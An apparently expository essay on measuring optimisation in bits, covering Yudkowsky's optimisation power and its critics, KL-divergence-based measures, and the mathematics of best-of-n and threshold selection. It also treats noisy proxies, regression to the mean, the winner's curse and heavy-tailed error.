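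Endorsement is yes or no, unlike Yudkowsky's measure, which has degrees. To recover degrees, Demski suggests comparing advisers. Carol ranks above Bob if Alice would still copy Carol after hearing Bob's choice, but would not still copy Bob after hearing Carol's. Demski expected these comparisons to form a consistent order, but a commenter found a counterexample. Suppose Yvonne and Zoe try to report a hidden coin toss, and Yvonne is wrong, say, a quarter of the time and Zoe one time in a hundred. A third adviser, Xavier, reports only whether Zoe is wrong. Alice would follow Yvonne over Xavier, who tells her nothing about the coin, and Zoe over Yvonne. A consistent order would then put Zoe above Xavier, but Alice wouldn't always follow Zoe over Xavier, because he sometimes reveals that Zoe is wrong. So endorsement avoids the artificial baseline but does not yet provide a scale.

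### Knowing how the optimiser works

If the baseline is what an observer expects, someone who fully understands a machine might seem to measure no optimisation in it, because its outcome wouldn't surprise them. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* found it odd that an optimisation algorithm would then not count as one if you wrote it yourself, because you know where it will end up.

A reply in the same discussion uses the example of a robot that tidies rooms. Suppose its owner thinks the room would have a one in 2,048 chance of being tidy this evening without the robot. If the robot tidies it, that outcome scores 11 bits. The score is the same even if the owner knows every line of the robot's program, because the baseline describes the room without the robot. The score would be higher if the owner were more confident that the room would have stayed untidy. Someone who dislikes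 reasoning about imaginary worlds can run an experiment instead, leaving the same mess twice and switching on the robot only once.

This deals with the puzzle about the program, but the score still depends on how much the owner knows about the room. An owner who was certain the room would stay untidy without the robot would have to give the robot an infinite score, and one who knew a cleaner was coming would give it zero. A score of 11 bits requires either that the owner was unsure what would have happened or that it was really random. If it was random, measuring a probability of 1/2,048 would take thousands of rooms, not just two.

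The experiment also requires an optimiser that someone can switch off, and nobody can remove the craters from Altair's foggy planet. Altair instead compares the craters with the other landscapes on which the probes might have landed, so the score depends on which landscapes the observer considered likely.

Some readers wanted a measure that didn't depend on anyone's knowledge. In the same discussion, Altair said he was trying to base one on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of something. He suggested that a system is being optimised when its complexity falls, and gave the example of an ice cube, which has lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water. He was still working through the mathematics. A blank page has lower complexity than a finished novel, though, so the measure would need to account for the writer's goal.

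### Power, pressure and effort

Optimisation power measures a result without counting the work done to reach it. An early commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the formula leaves out the number of trials and how many of them have to happen one after another. Somebody who tests a thousand random candidates and keeps the best will score about 11 bits on average, the same as somebody who builds an equally good candidate at the first attempt.

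In the discussion thread *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), one participant argued that the measure implicitly accounts for the resources a system uses. A system that spends all its time calculating will achieve little before its time runs out, so its score will be low. This argument works when there is a deadline or when others are competing for the same thing. If a slow search and a fast one can both take as long as they need, they can get the same score.

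Yudkowsky deliberately left effort out of his measure. A commenter asked him to compare two landscapes, one with a single hill and one with many, whose highest peaks are equally hard to hit at random. A climber who always walks uphill reaches the top of the single hill but may get stuck on a lower hill in the other landscape, so finding the highest peak among many seems to take a more powerful optimiser. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, and that effort depends on who is searching. A problem that is easy for a human engineer may be very hard for natural selection, which can only try out variations in DNA. He thought a measure of intelligence should account for efficiency, and suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used.

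It therefore helps to use separate terms. Optimisation power is a property of the outcome, optimisation pressure measures how hard the process selects, and effort is the trials, time and energy the process uses. ESA's search for astronauts exerted a pressure of 10.4 bits, and the effort included reviewing 22,523 applications.

A machine can raise its total score by repeating a task without getting any better at it. One reader gave the example of a machine that solves a small puzzle with eight equally likely positions, scoring 3 bits the first time and another 3 the second. The machine's average score per attempt describes it better, preferably over many attempts, since a few lucky or unlucky results could be misleading. Yudkowsky noticed something similar about the chess computer Deep Blue, which has to find good moves again in every game even though its programmers only had to write it once.

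Yudkowsky uses the same idea to explain why optimisation power is a poor guide to what impresses people. A solution that people see immediately does not seem improbable to them, even if a chimpanzee would never find it, because their baseline in effect already includes ordinary human intelligence. He thought this was one reason why many people at the time said that artificial intelligence had made no progress. Programs that did far better than chance still did worse than the obvious human solution.

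A commenter in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised another objection, using the example of two adjacent buttons. One produces the best possible world by your own standards, and the other produces a taco. Both take the same finger movement to press, but if the baseline covers all possible worlds, pressing the first scores enormously higher. The commenter thought the two presses should count as about equally hard.

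Most of the gap disappears if the baseline is pressing one of the two buttons at random. That gives an even chance of getting the best possible world, so choosing it deliberately is worth 1 bit, and the other bits are credited to whoever built the button. The commenter anticipated this reply and objected that finding a good baseline amounts to working out how hard everything is. For example, the baseline would have to reflect that tacos are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. The objection seems right, because the formula only converts an existing judgement about difficulty into bits.

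Armstrong also accepted that this measure gives an idiot king more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant. He did not consider this a fault, because the measure is meant to capture how powerful a system is in its actual position, not how powerful it could be in another. One of his readers objected that by this standard anyone who wins the lottery is a powerful optimiser. The reader wanted to judge a process by how well it does from many different starting points. This would separate skill from luck, and to some extent from wealth, but someone would have to choose the starting points.

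### Order without size

The measure depends only on the order of the outcomes, not on how much better one is than another. The second best of three equally likely outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or hardly better than the worst.

Armstrong showed that this becomes a serious problem when outcomes are uncertain. If the eight equally likely outcomes have values from 0 to 7, a gamble with even chances of value 7 and value 4 scores (3 + 1)/2 = 2 bits, the same as getting value 6 for certain. Raising the best outcome's value from 7 to ten trillion leaves the order unchanged, so the scores stay the same, but the gamble is now far better than a certain 6. If the second-best outcome's value then rises to one less than ten trillion, getting that outcome for certain is far better than the gamble, but the two scores are still equal at 2 bits.

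One possible repair, ranking gambles as outcomes in their own right, gives an infinite score to a certainty of the best outcome. Armstrong considered the set of all possible gambles over the eight outcomes, with every gamble equally likely. A certainty of the best outcome is only one of infinitely many gambles in that set, so its baseline probability is zero.

Altair replies to objections of this sort that optimisation involves only moving up an ordering. He gives an example with five states ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best. An agent has to choose between two gambles, one with a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the other with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. To decide, it needs to know how much better E is than D, and how much worse A is than B. Altair thinks this need for numerical values, or utilities, distinguishes agents from other optimisers. Natural selection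 involves no such choice, since it produces variants and some of them die. His reply supports using an ordering for a result that has already occurred, but it doesn't help someone compare two policies with uncertain results.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel first tried a small change to the formula. They replaced the share of baseline probability that lies on outcomes at least as good as the one achieved with the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from those outcomes. Because utilities have no natural zero, they measured each one from the worst outcome upwards. But adding an imaginary outcome that is terrible and has no chance of happening then changes the scores. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 4 and 8, the best one scores 0.58 bits. After adding an impossible outcome worth minus one million, it scores 1.58. They say this trick can push scores down as far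 as one likes, but their formula doesn't seem to behave that way. As the imaginary outcome gets worse, the scores approach Yudkowsky's, so the sizes of the utilities lose their influence.

### Optimisation as shorter descriptions

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, converts utilities to bits in a different way. An efficient code gives short codewords to common things and long ones to rare things. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for E and four symbols for Q. In the best code for a given set of probabilities, the length of each codeword equals the surprisal of the thing it encodes.

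Wentworth describes optimising as lowering the average number of bits needed to describe the world. The description uses a code based on a model in which desirable states are probable, so those states get shorter descriptions. For someone who wants a house, a finished house has a short description and a pile of timber has a long one, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

Any set of utilities defines a model of this kind, at least if the number of outcomes is finite. The model gives each outcome a probability proportional to 2^u, where u is its utility. Outcomes with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 get probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and descriptions of 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit, so minimising the average description length is the same as maximising expected utility, the average utility weighted by probability.

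As MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel point out, the equivalence is so close that the bits measure nothing new. The number of bits depends on an arbitrary choice of unit of utility. Utilities of 0, 2 and 4 express the same preferences as 0, 1 and 2, because they lead to the same choice between any two gambles. But with the larger numbers, the descriptions take 4.39, 2.39 and 0.39 bits, so going from the worst outcome to the best saves 4 bits instead of 2.

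The approach works better as a new way to interpret utility functions, which was Wentworth's main aim. The average description length is the entropy of the actual outcomes plus the KL divergence of their distribution from the model. An optimiser can therefore shorten this length by making the world more predictable or more like the model. If the entropy is fixed, as it may be in some physical systems, maximising utility amounts to making the world as much like the model as possible.

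### Six requirements and what they leave

In a follow-up three months after their first essay, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel used the same method Shannon had used to measure information. They listed the properties a good measure should have, then looked for formulas that satisfied them. Their measure would compare the baseline with the probabilities that an action produces, given a set of utilities.

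| Requirement | Meaning | Yudkowsky's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Small changes in probabilities or utilities never make the score jump | Fails |
| Scaling | Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number changes nothing | Passes |
| Translation | Adding the same number to all utilities changes nothing | Passes |
| Zero point | An action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores 0 | Fails |
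| Monotonicity | An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score | Fails |
| Linearity | Choosing between two actions by lot scores the weighted average of their scores | Passes |

They also wanted the measure to be interesting and not weird, which they left informal.

Three equally likely outcomes, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, are enough to show all three failures. Suppose one action guarantees the middle outcome and another gives even chances of the worst and the best. The first has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2, but Yudkowsky's measure gives it 0.58 bits and the gamble 0.79. The gamble even has a lower expected utility than doing nothing, which has 2.33. Doing nothing scores 0.72 bits rather than zero, because of the contribution of chance. If the utility of the middle outcome rises gradually from 3 to 4, the score of the best outcome stays at 1.58 bits until the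 two are tied, then suddenly drops to 0.58.

The main result is that any measure that meets all six requirements is just expected utility on another scale. Linearity means that the score of an action is an average of scores for single outcomes. By monotonicity, these averages must rank all actions just as expected utility does. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that the outcome scores can differ from the utilities only in their zero and their unit. The baseline sets the zero, which leaves

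score = (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the baseline) / unit

The unit could be the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes, as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested using the standard deviation of utility in the baseline instead. In the example, the guaranteed middle outcome is 0.39 standard deviations above the baseline and the gamble is 0.20 below it. Measuring in standard deviations is a sensible way to report results and works well for weak optimisers, but the score is no longer in bits.

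The proof doesn't rule out a better answer, since the unit might depend on the baseline in an informative way. The two authors took the result as moderately strong evidence against this, and considered dropping a requirement.

A reader of the follow-up questioned whether the score should be tied to expected utility at all. Suppose someone who wants money can take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. Under the follow-up's requirements, the job gets the higher score, though the robbery may well be harder to pull off. Someone replied that we may want to give credit only for useful optimisation. The example suggests that people mean at least two things by optimisation: how much a process improves matters and how hard its result was to bring about. Expected utility measures improvement, while bits more naturally measure difficulty, which may be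 why the two are hard to combine.

### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in the field, proposed a measure that uses both. He starts from how much an action disturbs the baseline, whether for better or worse, and uses the KL divergence to measure this. The score is then the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least the same expected utility:

score = the minimum of D(baseline‖P), over all distributions P with at least the action's expected utility

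Any disturbance beyond the smallest change that would have achieved the same expected utility does not count as optimisation. In the example, guaranteeing the middle outcome is a drastic change because it rules out the other two. But probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for the worst, middle and best outcomes would give the same expected utility of 3. This is the smallest change that does so, and it is only 0.14 bits from the baseline.

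An action that makes things worse has a negative score. The size of the score is the smallest change to the action's distribution that would restore the baseline's expected utility.

| | Doing nothing | Middle outcome guaranteed | Even chances of worst and best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.33 | 3 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky's measure, in bits | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Standard deviations from baseline | 0 | +0.39 | −0.20 |
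| Garrabrant's measure, in bits | 0 | +0.14 | −0.02 |

Garrabrant's measure meets every requirement except linearity. A machine that raises the chance of success from 50% to 90% scores 0.74 bits. If its owner tosses a coin to decide whether to use it, the chance of success is 70%. Linearity would require half of 0.74, or 0.37 bits, but the score is 0.13. Small improvements score disproportionately few bits, and the last few percentage points before certainty score very many. The measure therefore can't be calculated by scoring single outcomes and taking an average, the way entropy is calculated by averaging surprisal.

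The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also matters. Garrabrant's formula averages over the baseline, so an action that guarantees the best outcome gets an infinite score, because it rules out outcomes the baseline allowed. Averaging over the action's outcomes instead would give the guarantee a score of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, the same as on Yudkowsky's measure. The two authors say that other measures of disturbance are possible. This reversed order seems the better choice for actions that rule outcomes out.

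They left open how to combine scores over a series of steps, which they thought was the most interesting direction for further work. Shannon required the information from independent events to add up. This is harder to require of optimisation because, in the example of the three coin tosses, two heads and a tail score 2 bits when each toss is scored separately but only 1 bit when the tosses are scored as a whole.

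## How many bits a single filter supplies

Someone who wants a candidate from the top thousandth of a pool can search in two ways. With a threshold filter, the searcher sets the standard in advance and tests candidates until one meets it. With best-of-n, the searcher tests a fixed number of candidates, n, and keeps the highest scorer. The calculations below assume that the score measures exactly the quality wanted. The next section covers errors in the score, which change the results considerably.

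A threshold with pass rate p supplies log₂(1/p) bits, and finding one candidate who passes takes 1/p tests on average. For the top thousandth, that means 9.97 bits and an average of 1,000 tests, though half of all searches finish within 693 tests and about one in seven takes more than 2,000. *Common Selection Scenarios*, a guide to such calculations, warns that someone who demands the top 0.001% and screens only a few thousand candidates may find nobody. With 3,000 candidates, the chance of that is 97%.

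Picking the best of n candidates always yields a winner, but the winner may not be in the top 1/n of the population. The best of 1,000 is in the top thousandth only 63% of the time. The essay *The power of selection* explains that this chance approaches 1 − 1/e as n grows. Calling the best of a million a one-in-a-million find is therefore roughly right, though more than a third of such searches end with something less rare.

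A searcher who doesn't know a threshold's pass rate can still estimate its strength from the number of attempts. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that if the first success comes on attempt M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals, on average, the threshold's strength in nats. Success on the fifth attempt, for example, gives 2.08 nats, or 3 bits. A single estimate is rough, since success on the first attempt gives zero, but the average over many searches approaches the true value.

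### Choosing among n draws

Choosing one of n draws can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of n, whatever rule makes the choice. Suppose a share q of the baseline has some property. The chosen candidate can have it only if at least one of the n candidates has it, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Therefore

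P(the chosen one has it) ≤ P(at least one of the n has it) ≤ nq

If one person in 10,000 has perfect pitch, a choirmaster who listens to 100 people and picks one can raise the chance of getting perfect pitch from 0.01% to just under 1%. Picking one of n candidates lowers the surprisal of an outcome by at most log₂ n bits. The KL divergence of the distribution after selection from the one before it can't exceed log₂ n bits either, because it is an average of logarithms of probability ratios that are at most n.

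The proof makes no assumption about how the choice is made. In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) define a selection rule as any way of picking one of the n draws, however it depends on them. The limit would be the same for a choirmaster with a computer that predicts each singer's entire career. The draws don't have to be independent, as long as each comes from the baseline. Independence only lets us calculate the middle term exactly, as 1 − (1 − q)^n.

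Block and Polyanskiy also studied how many draws a given change in the odds requires. If the desired distribution makes some outcome M times as likely as the baseline does, the bound implies that reproducing it exactly takes at least M draws. A method that John von Neumann published in 1951 needs only somewhat more. It accepts each draw with a probability proportional to how many times as likely the desired distribution makes it, so on average one draw in M is accepted. With M = 1,000, about 4,600 draws give a 99% chance of accepting at least one.

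The number of draws needed for exact imitation depends on the largest ratio, which can be far above the average. For example, a distribution might copy the baseline 99% of the time and otherwise pick from a group that makes up a billionth of the baseline. Its KL divergence from the baseline is only 0.22 bits, but members of the small group have become ten million times as likely, so an exact imitation takes at least ten million draws. Someone who can tolerate a 1% error can take the first draw. Block and Polyanskiy therefore concentrated on approximate imitation, where the number of draws depends on how much error is acceptable.

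### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n multiplies an outcome's probability by a factor that depends on its rank in the baseline and reaches n only at the very top. If there are no ties, a candidate that beats a share u of the baseline wins when the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be that candidate, so best-of-n makes it n·u^(n−1) times as likely as a single draw does. With n = 1,000, only outcomes in the top 0.7% of the baseline become more likely. An outcome at the very top becomes 1,000 times as likely, one at the 99.9th percentile 368 times as likely, and one at the 99th percentile about 1/23 as likely.

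(*BOND* (2024), a paper on training language models to imitate best-of-n, gives the exact formula when ties can occur. It multiplies the baseline probability by a sum of n terms, none of them greater than 1, so the limit of n is visible in the formula.)

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of these factors:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u for the winner)

For a single random draw, ln u averages −1. The chance that all n draws have a u below some level x is xⁿ, so the winner's u behaves like the nth root of a single draw's, and its logarithm averages −1/n. This gives

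KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

For n = 1,000 that is 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. For large n the divergence is about one nat, or 1.44 bits, below the limit of log₂ n. No other rule for choosing among n independent draws has a higher divergence, because for every q, best-of-n has the highest possible probability, 1 − (1 − q)^n, of choosing an outcome from the top fraction q.

Small values of n supply few bits. The better of two draws has a divergence of 0.28 bits, and the best of ten about 2. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* applies the formula to language models, where best-of-n means that the model writes n answers and the one a scoring program rates highest is kept. Reaching 10 nats this way would take around 60,000 answers, and every further nat multiplies that number by 2.7. OpenAI therefore considered the method suitable only for small amounts of optimisation.

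OpenAI stated the formula for distributions in which no single outcome has a positive probability. Papers on language models commonly treated it as exact, although a model that writes answers of limited length has a finite number of possible answers. Beirami and colleagues proved that in such cases the formula gives only an upper bound. Their simplest example amounts to a fair coin for which heads is the better result. The best of ten tosses is almost always heads, so its divergence from a single toss is 0.99 bits, while the formula gives 2.02. With more tosses, the formula's value grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, because selection can at most make heads certain.

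The formula works well when the same outcome is unlikely to turn up twice among the n draws. Beirami and colleagues compared both figures for a small language model from Google. For questions like "What is the capital of France?", where the answers vary little, the formula was already too high at around 20 answers. They also constructed a case with five outcomes, the best of which has a probability of one in 10,000. In that case the divergence levels off early, once the search has nearly eliminated the worse outcomes, and rises again only when n approaches 10,000 and the best outcome starts to appear.

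*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the proof to a wider range of cases and shows how the missing bits are lost. In its argument, every draw has a hidden score so fine that ties never occur, and the visible outcome is a coarser version of that score. The formula is exact for the hidden scores. Going from hidden scores to visible outcomes merges some possibilities, which can lower the KL divergence but never raise it.

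### Three figures for the best of a thousand

The winner's average optimisation power is a third figure, higher than the other two. For a single random draw, the power in nats follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the winner has the largest of n such values. The average of the largest is the same as the average time, in years, for all of n light bulbs to fail, if each lasts a year on average and doesn't wear with age. The first fails after 1/n of a year on average, the next after another 1/(n − 1), and so on until the last, which takes a full year more. The total is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which for n = 1,000 is 7.49 nats, or 10.8 bits.

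| Figure for n = 1,000 | Bits | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| log₂ n | 9.97 | At most, how much likelier can choosing among 1,000 draws make any outcome? |
| KL divergence | 8.5 | On average, how much evidence does a result give that it is the best of 1,000 and not a single draw? |
| Average optimisation power | 10.8 | How rare is the winner among single draws, on average? |

The third figure can exceed the first because it includes luck. Even a single draw scores 1.44 bits on average, so choosing among a thousand adds 9.4 bits. The winner can also score far above its average of 10.8 bits. It reaches 20 bits about once in a thousand searches, 1,000 times as often as a single draw does, so the factor-of-n bound still holds.

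A threshold that passes one candidate in 1,000 scores higher on the last two measures, with a KL divergence of 9.97 bits and an average optimisation power of 11.4 bits. It also takes 1,000 tests on average, but it uses them better because the search stops as soon as a candidate passes, however many tests that takes.

Best-of-n does better than a threshold if what matters is the distance from the baseline rather than the number of tests. Beirami and colleagues compared the two by win rate, the chance that the result beats a fresh random draw. The best of four wins 80% of the time, because each of the five candidates, counting the fresh draw, is equally likely to be the best, and four of them were in the original set. Its KL divergence from the baseline is 0.92 bits. A threshold with the same divergence passes 53% of candidates and wins only 74% of the time, since it treats a candidate that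 barely passes the same as an outstanding one. A threshold that uses four tests on average wins 88% of the time, but its divergence is 2 bits.

### From bits to standard deviations

*Common Selection Scenarios* points out that everyone who passes a threshold is at or above the cut-off, so the cut-off is only a lower bound on their average quality. For a normally distributed trait, the table gives this average next to the average for the best of n, with all distances in standard deviations.

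| Rarity | Bits | Cut-off | Average of the best of n | Average of those above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 1.28 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 2.33 | 2.51 | 2.67 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.09 | 3.24 | 3.37 |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 | 4.75 | 4.86 | 4.95 |
| 1 in 8 billion | 32.9 | 6.33 | 6.41 | 6.48 |

The last column also gives an upper limit on the average score from any rule for choosing among n draws. *When to use quantilization* describes a theorem by Jessica Taylor about an agent that must not make any action more than t times as likely as the baseline does. The agent gets the highest average score by picking at random from the top 1/t of the baseline. Choosing among 1,000 draws can't make any outcome more than 1,000 times as likely, so no rule can average more than 3.37 standard deviations, and keeping the best draw already averages 3.24.

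The gain from testing more candidates diminishes quickly. Testing ten candidates instead of one gains 1.54 standard deviations, while going from a thousand to a million gains 1.62 and requires 999,000 more tests. Going from a million to everyone alive gains another 1.55.

Other ways of selecting face the same diminishing returns. Mroueh showed that if the baseline scores are normal, no method can raise the average score by more than √(2 × KL) standard deviations, with the KL divergence in nats. For the best of 1,000, this limit is 3.44 and the actual gain is 3.24, so another method with the same divergence could add only about 0.2 standard deviations. A larger gain is possible only if the scores have fatter tails than a normal distribution.

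Selecting for several qualities at once yields less of each. According to *The power of selection*, a search that reaches s standard deviations on the equally weighted total of m independent scores averages s/√m on each score. The best of 1,000 candidates by the total of nine independent skills therefore averages only 1.08 standard deviations above the mean on each skill. Uneven weights can be a better choice. Accepting an average of 3 standard deviations instead of 3.24 on the most important skill allows an average of 1.2 on a second one.

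OpenAI describes measuring how quality grows with n by drawing one large sample and considering every group of n within it, instead of running each search many times. Five draws, for example, contain ten groups of three. The best draw wins in six of them, the second best in three and the third best in one, so adding their qualities with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 estimates the average result of best-of-three.

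### Heavy tails and hard limits

How far each extra bit of selection raises the cut-off depends on the shape of the distribution far from the mean. In an exponential distribution, which describes many waiting times, each bit doubles the pool and raises the cut-off by the same 0.69 standard deviations. Large fortunes and large cities roughly follow power laws, in which each doubling of size makes a case rarer by a fixed factor. The next table uses a power law in which a case ten times as large is a thousand times as rare.

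| Cut-off in standard deviations above the mean | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.1 | 4.75 | 6.3 |
| Exponential | 5.9 | 12.8 | 21.8 |
| Power law | 9.8 | 114 | about 2,300 |

In the power-law case, ten more bits multiply the size of the find by about ten, however many bits the searcher has already used. So someone looking for the most valuable of many inventions may have good reason to continue long after someone looking for the tallest recruit would gain little by continuing.

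*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) covers tails between those in the first two rows, and some heavier than the second. If the probability of exceeding x falls roughly like e^(−x^θ), the gain from best-of-n grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ). The bell curve has θ = 2, which gives the square root of ln n, and the exponential has θ = 1, which gives ln n. With θ = 1/2, the gain can grow as the square of ln n. Power laws have even heavier tails, so this bound doesn't apply to them.

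Some scores have a maximum, and once a search has reached it, further bits of selection add nothing. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the number of heads in 100 tosses has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 3. The maximum, 100 heads, is 3.3 standard deviations above the mean and has a surprisal of 15 bits.

### Combining filters

How far two above-median tests fall short of 2 bits depends on how strongly their scores are correlated. Suppose the scores are normal and have a correlation of 0.5. Each score can then be treated as the sum of two equally variable parts: a general ability that both tests measure and a specific skill that only one of them measures. A person scores above the median on a test when the specific skill exceeds their shortfall in general ability, and passes both tests when both specific skills exceed it. The shortfall and the two skills are independent draws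 from the same bell curve, so there is a one in three chance that the shortfall is the smallest and the person passes both tests.

One person in three therefore passes both tests, which is 1.58 bits. The first test supplies 1 bit, but two-thirds of those who pass it also pass the second, so the second adds only 0.58. A correlation of −0.5 instead raises the total to 2.58 bits, because only one person in six passes both tests.

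The same reasoning works for any number of tests. With ten tests, all correlated at 0.5, the shortfall must be the smallest of eleven quantities, so one person in eleven passes them all. That is 3.5 bits, compared with 10 for independent tests, and reaching 10 bits would take 1,023 tests. Each later test adds little because the people who remain already have high general ability.

In *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*, Wentworth argues that the number of people to search grows exponentially with the number of required skills, unless the correlation between skills rises rapidly as more are added. The example is an exception, because the correlation stays at 0.5 yet the search grows only in proportion to the number of tests. His conclusion holds up better for weakly correlated skills. At a correlation of 0.1, ten above-median tests still supply a little over 7 bits.

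A filter can also supply more bits per test if each candidate consists of parts that can be chosen separately. Suppose a coach needs a pair of relay runners, and the pair's result is the sum of two independent legs that vary equally. Testing 200 pairs and keeping the best gives a result 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the coach instead uses the 200 tests to try 100 runners for each leg and pairs the two winners, the result is 3.55 standard deviations above the mean. The second method in effect chooses among 10,000 possible pairs, so its limit is 13.3 bits instead of 7.6. *The power of selection* applies this to chromosomes. Choosing each of 23 equal parts separately raises the result √23, or 4.8, times as far above the mean as choosing among the same number of complete sets.

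### The ceiling set by the pool

If candidates can't be assembled from parts, Wentworth's ceiling of about 33 bits for ten billion people applies no matter how good the test is. A better test only brings the searcher closer to the best person who exists. If a project needs someone with a rarity of 40 bits, the chance that such a person is alive is a little under 1%.

Every additional requirement uses up part of those 33 bits. Wentworth's search for someone to engineer a manticore starts by requiring about 20 bits of expertise in developmental biology, which leaves roughly 9,500 candidates in a world of ten billion. Suppose the person must also be in the top 1/32 for communication, and that this is independent of the biology. About 300 candidates remain. Requiring the same level of quantitative thinking leaves about nine, and another such requirement leaves an expected 0.3 candidates. Each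 of these 5-bit requirements multiplies the number of people the searcher must test by 32.

Selecting one person from everyone on Earth supplies about 33 bits, which is only three bits for each of eleven independent skills. Someone who tested everyone should therefore expect to find only about one person in the top eighth for all eleven.

Wentworth mentions that a person with most of the skills is sometimes enough. If the requirement is to be above the median in ten independent skills, one person in 1,024 qualifies. If any nine of the ten will do, 11 people in 1,024 qualify, and the search becomes eleven times shorter. If every skill is necessary, the remaining options are to enlarge the pool or train someone in the missing skills.

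## What a noisy or mismatched filter selects

An orchestra that wants a player for the next twenty years has to choose after hearing each candidate play for a few minutes. The quality it wants is the target, and the audition score is a proxy, the measurement the filter selects on. The calculations so far treated the two as identical. When they differ, the filter applies fewer bits of selection to the target than to the proxy.

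If target and proxy are jointly normally distributed with correlation r, selecting on the proxy shifts the target's average by r times as many standard deviations as it shifts the proxy's average. When both are measured in standard deviations from their means, the target equals r times the proxy plus a remainder that is independent of the proxy. Selecting on the proxy therefore doesn't affect the remainder, which still averages zero among those selected.

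Suppose the correlation r between proxy and target is 0.5, and a filter keeps the top one in 1,000 by proxy, which is 10 bits of selection. Those who pass average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy but only 1.68 on the target. About one person in 22 reaches that target level, so it is worth 4.4 bits. Another ten bits of selection add only 2.8, because the top one in a million by proxy average 2.47 standard deviations above the mean on the target, a level that about one person in 150 reaches (7.2 bits). A level's rarity in bits grows roughly as the square of its distance from the mean, so under very strong selection the gain on the target is only about r² of the bits applied to the proxy, here a quarter.

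*Common Selection Scenarios* gives the gain from best-of-n as r times the expected maximum of n draws, and says that n usually matters more than r. This is true of tiny pools, where adding a third candidate to a pool of two raises the gain by half. But with ten candidates and an r of 0.5, doubling r to 1 raises the gain as much as enlarging the pool to almost 600.

A weak proxy can be enough if selection is strong and the requirement is modest. The same guide considers cloning elite military dogs, with a correlation of about 0.7 between a donor's quality and its clone's. Clones of a donor 4 standard deviations above the mean would average 2.8 standard deviations above it. If a dog needs to be 2 standard deviations above the mean to pass its training, about 2% of ordinary dogs would pass, compared with 88% of these clones.

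### Regression to the mean and the winner's curse

The same formula explains regression to the mean, the tendency of people who stand out on one measure to stand out less on another. With r = 0.5, a candidate 3 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy is on average 1.5 above it on the target. Likewise, a candidate 3 above on the target is on average 1.5 above on the proxy, so the very best candidates mostly have unremarkable proxy scores. A filter that keeps the top one in 1,000 by proxy keeps only about 5% of the true top one in 1,000.

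In many cases the score is the target plus an independent error, in the same units. The best estimate of a candidate's target then keeps only part of the score's distance from the mean:

share kept = variance of target / (variance of target + variance of error)

The share of the variance in test scores that comes from true ability equals r², where r is the correlation between scores and ability. Suppose true ability has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and the test's error varies just as much. Then r² is one half, so someone who scores 130, which is 30 points above the mean, probably has an ability of about 115.

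Selectors who take scores at face value therefore overrate the winner, even if the errors average zero over the whole pool. This overestimate, called the winner's curse, grows with the number of candidates. At r = 0.5, the error has three times the variance of the target. Measured in standard deviations of the target, the best of ten candidates has an average score of 3.1 and an average true value of 0.8. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 6.5 and 1.6, so the larger search finds a better candidate but increases the overestimate from 2.3 to 4.9.

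Shrinking every score by the same proportion corrects the estimates without changing the ranking. The ranking can change when some scores are more reliable than others. A score of 6 on the test above shrinks to 1.5, while a score of 4 on a test whose error has the same variance as the target shrinks to 2, so the candidate with the lower score has the higher estimate.

The candidate that scores highest on the proxy is also unlikely to be the best on the target. At r = 0.5, it is the best a little over a quarter of the time among ten candidates, about 10% of the time among 100 and about 4% among 1,000. *Common Selection Scenarios* gives the limit as 1/n, the same as guessing. For normal variables the chance falls much more slowly, and the 4% chance among 1,000 candidates is still about 40 times that of a random guess.

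### When the error has a heavy tail

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Only a mild version of it holds when the measure's error is normally distributed and independent of the quantity we want. Stronger selection then gives diminishing returns but never lowers the average of that quantity. Other kinds of error can do more harm, even when they are very rare.

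Suppose an office measures candidates perfectly, except that a clerical error adds 10 standard deviations to one score in 10,000. The correlation between score and target is then 0.995.

| Filter keeps the top | Bits | Share of those kept who owe it to a slip | Average target of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 1% | 2.64 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 10% | 3.06 |
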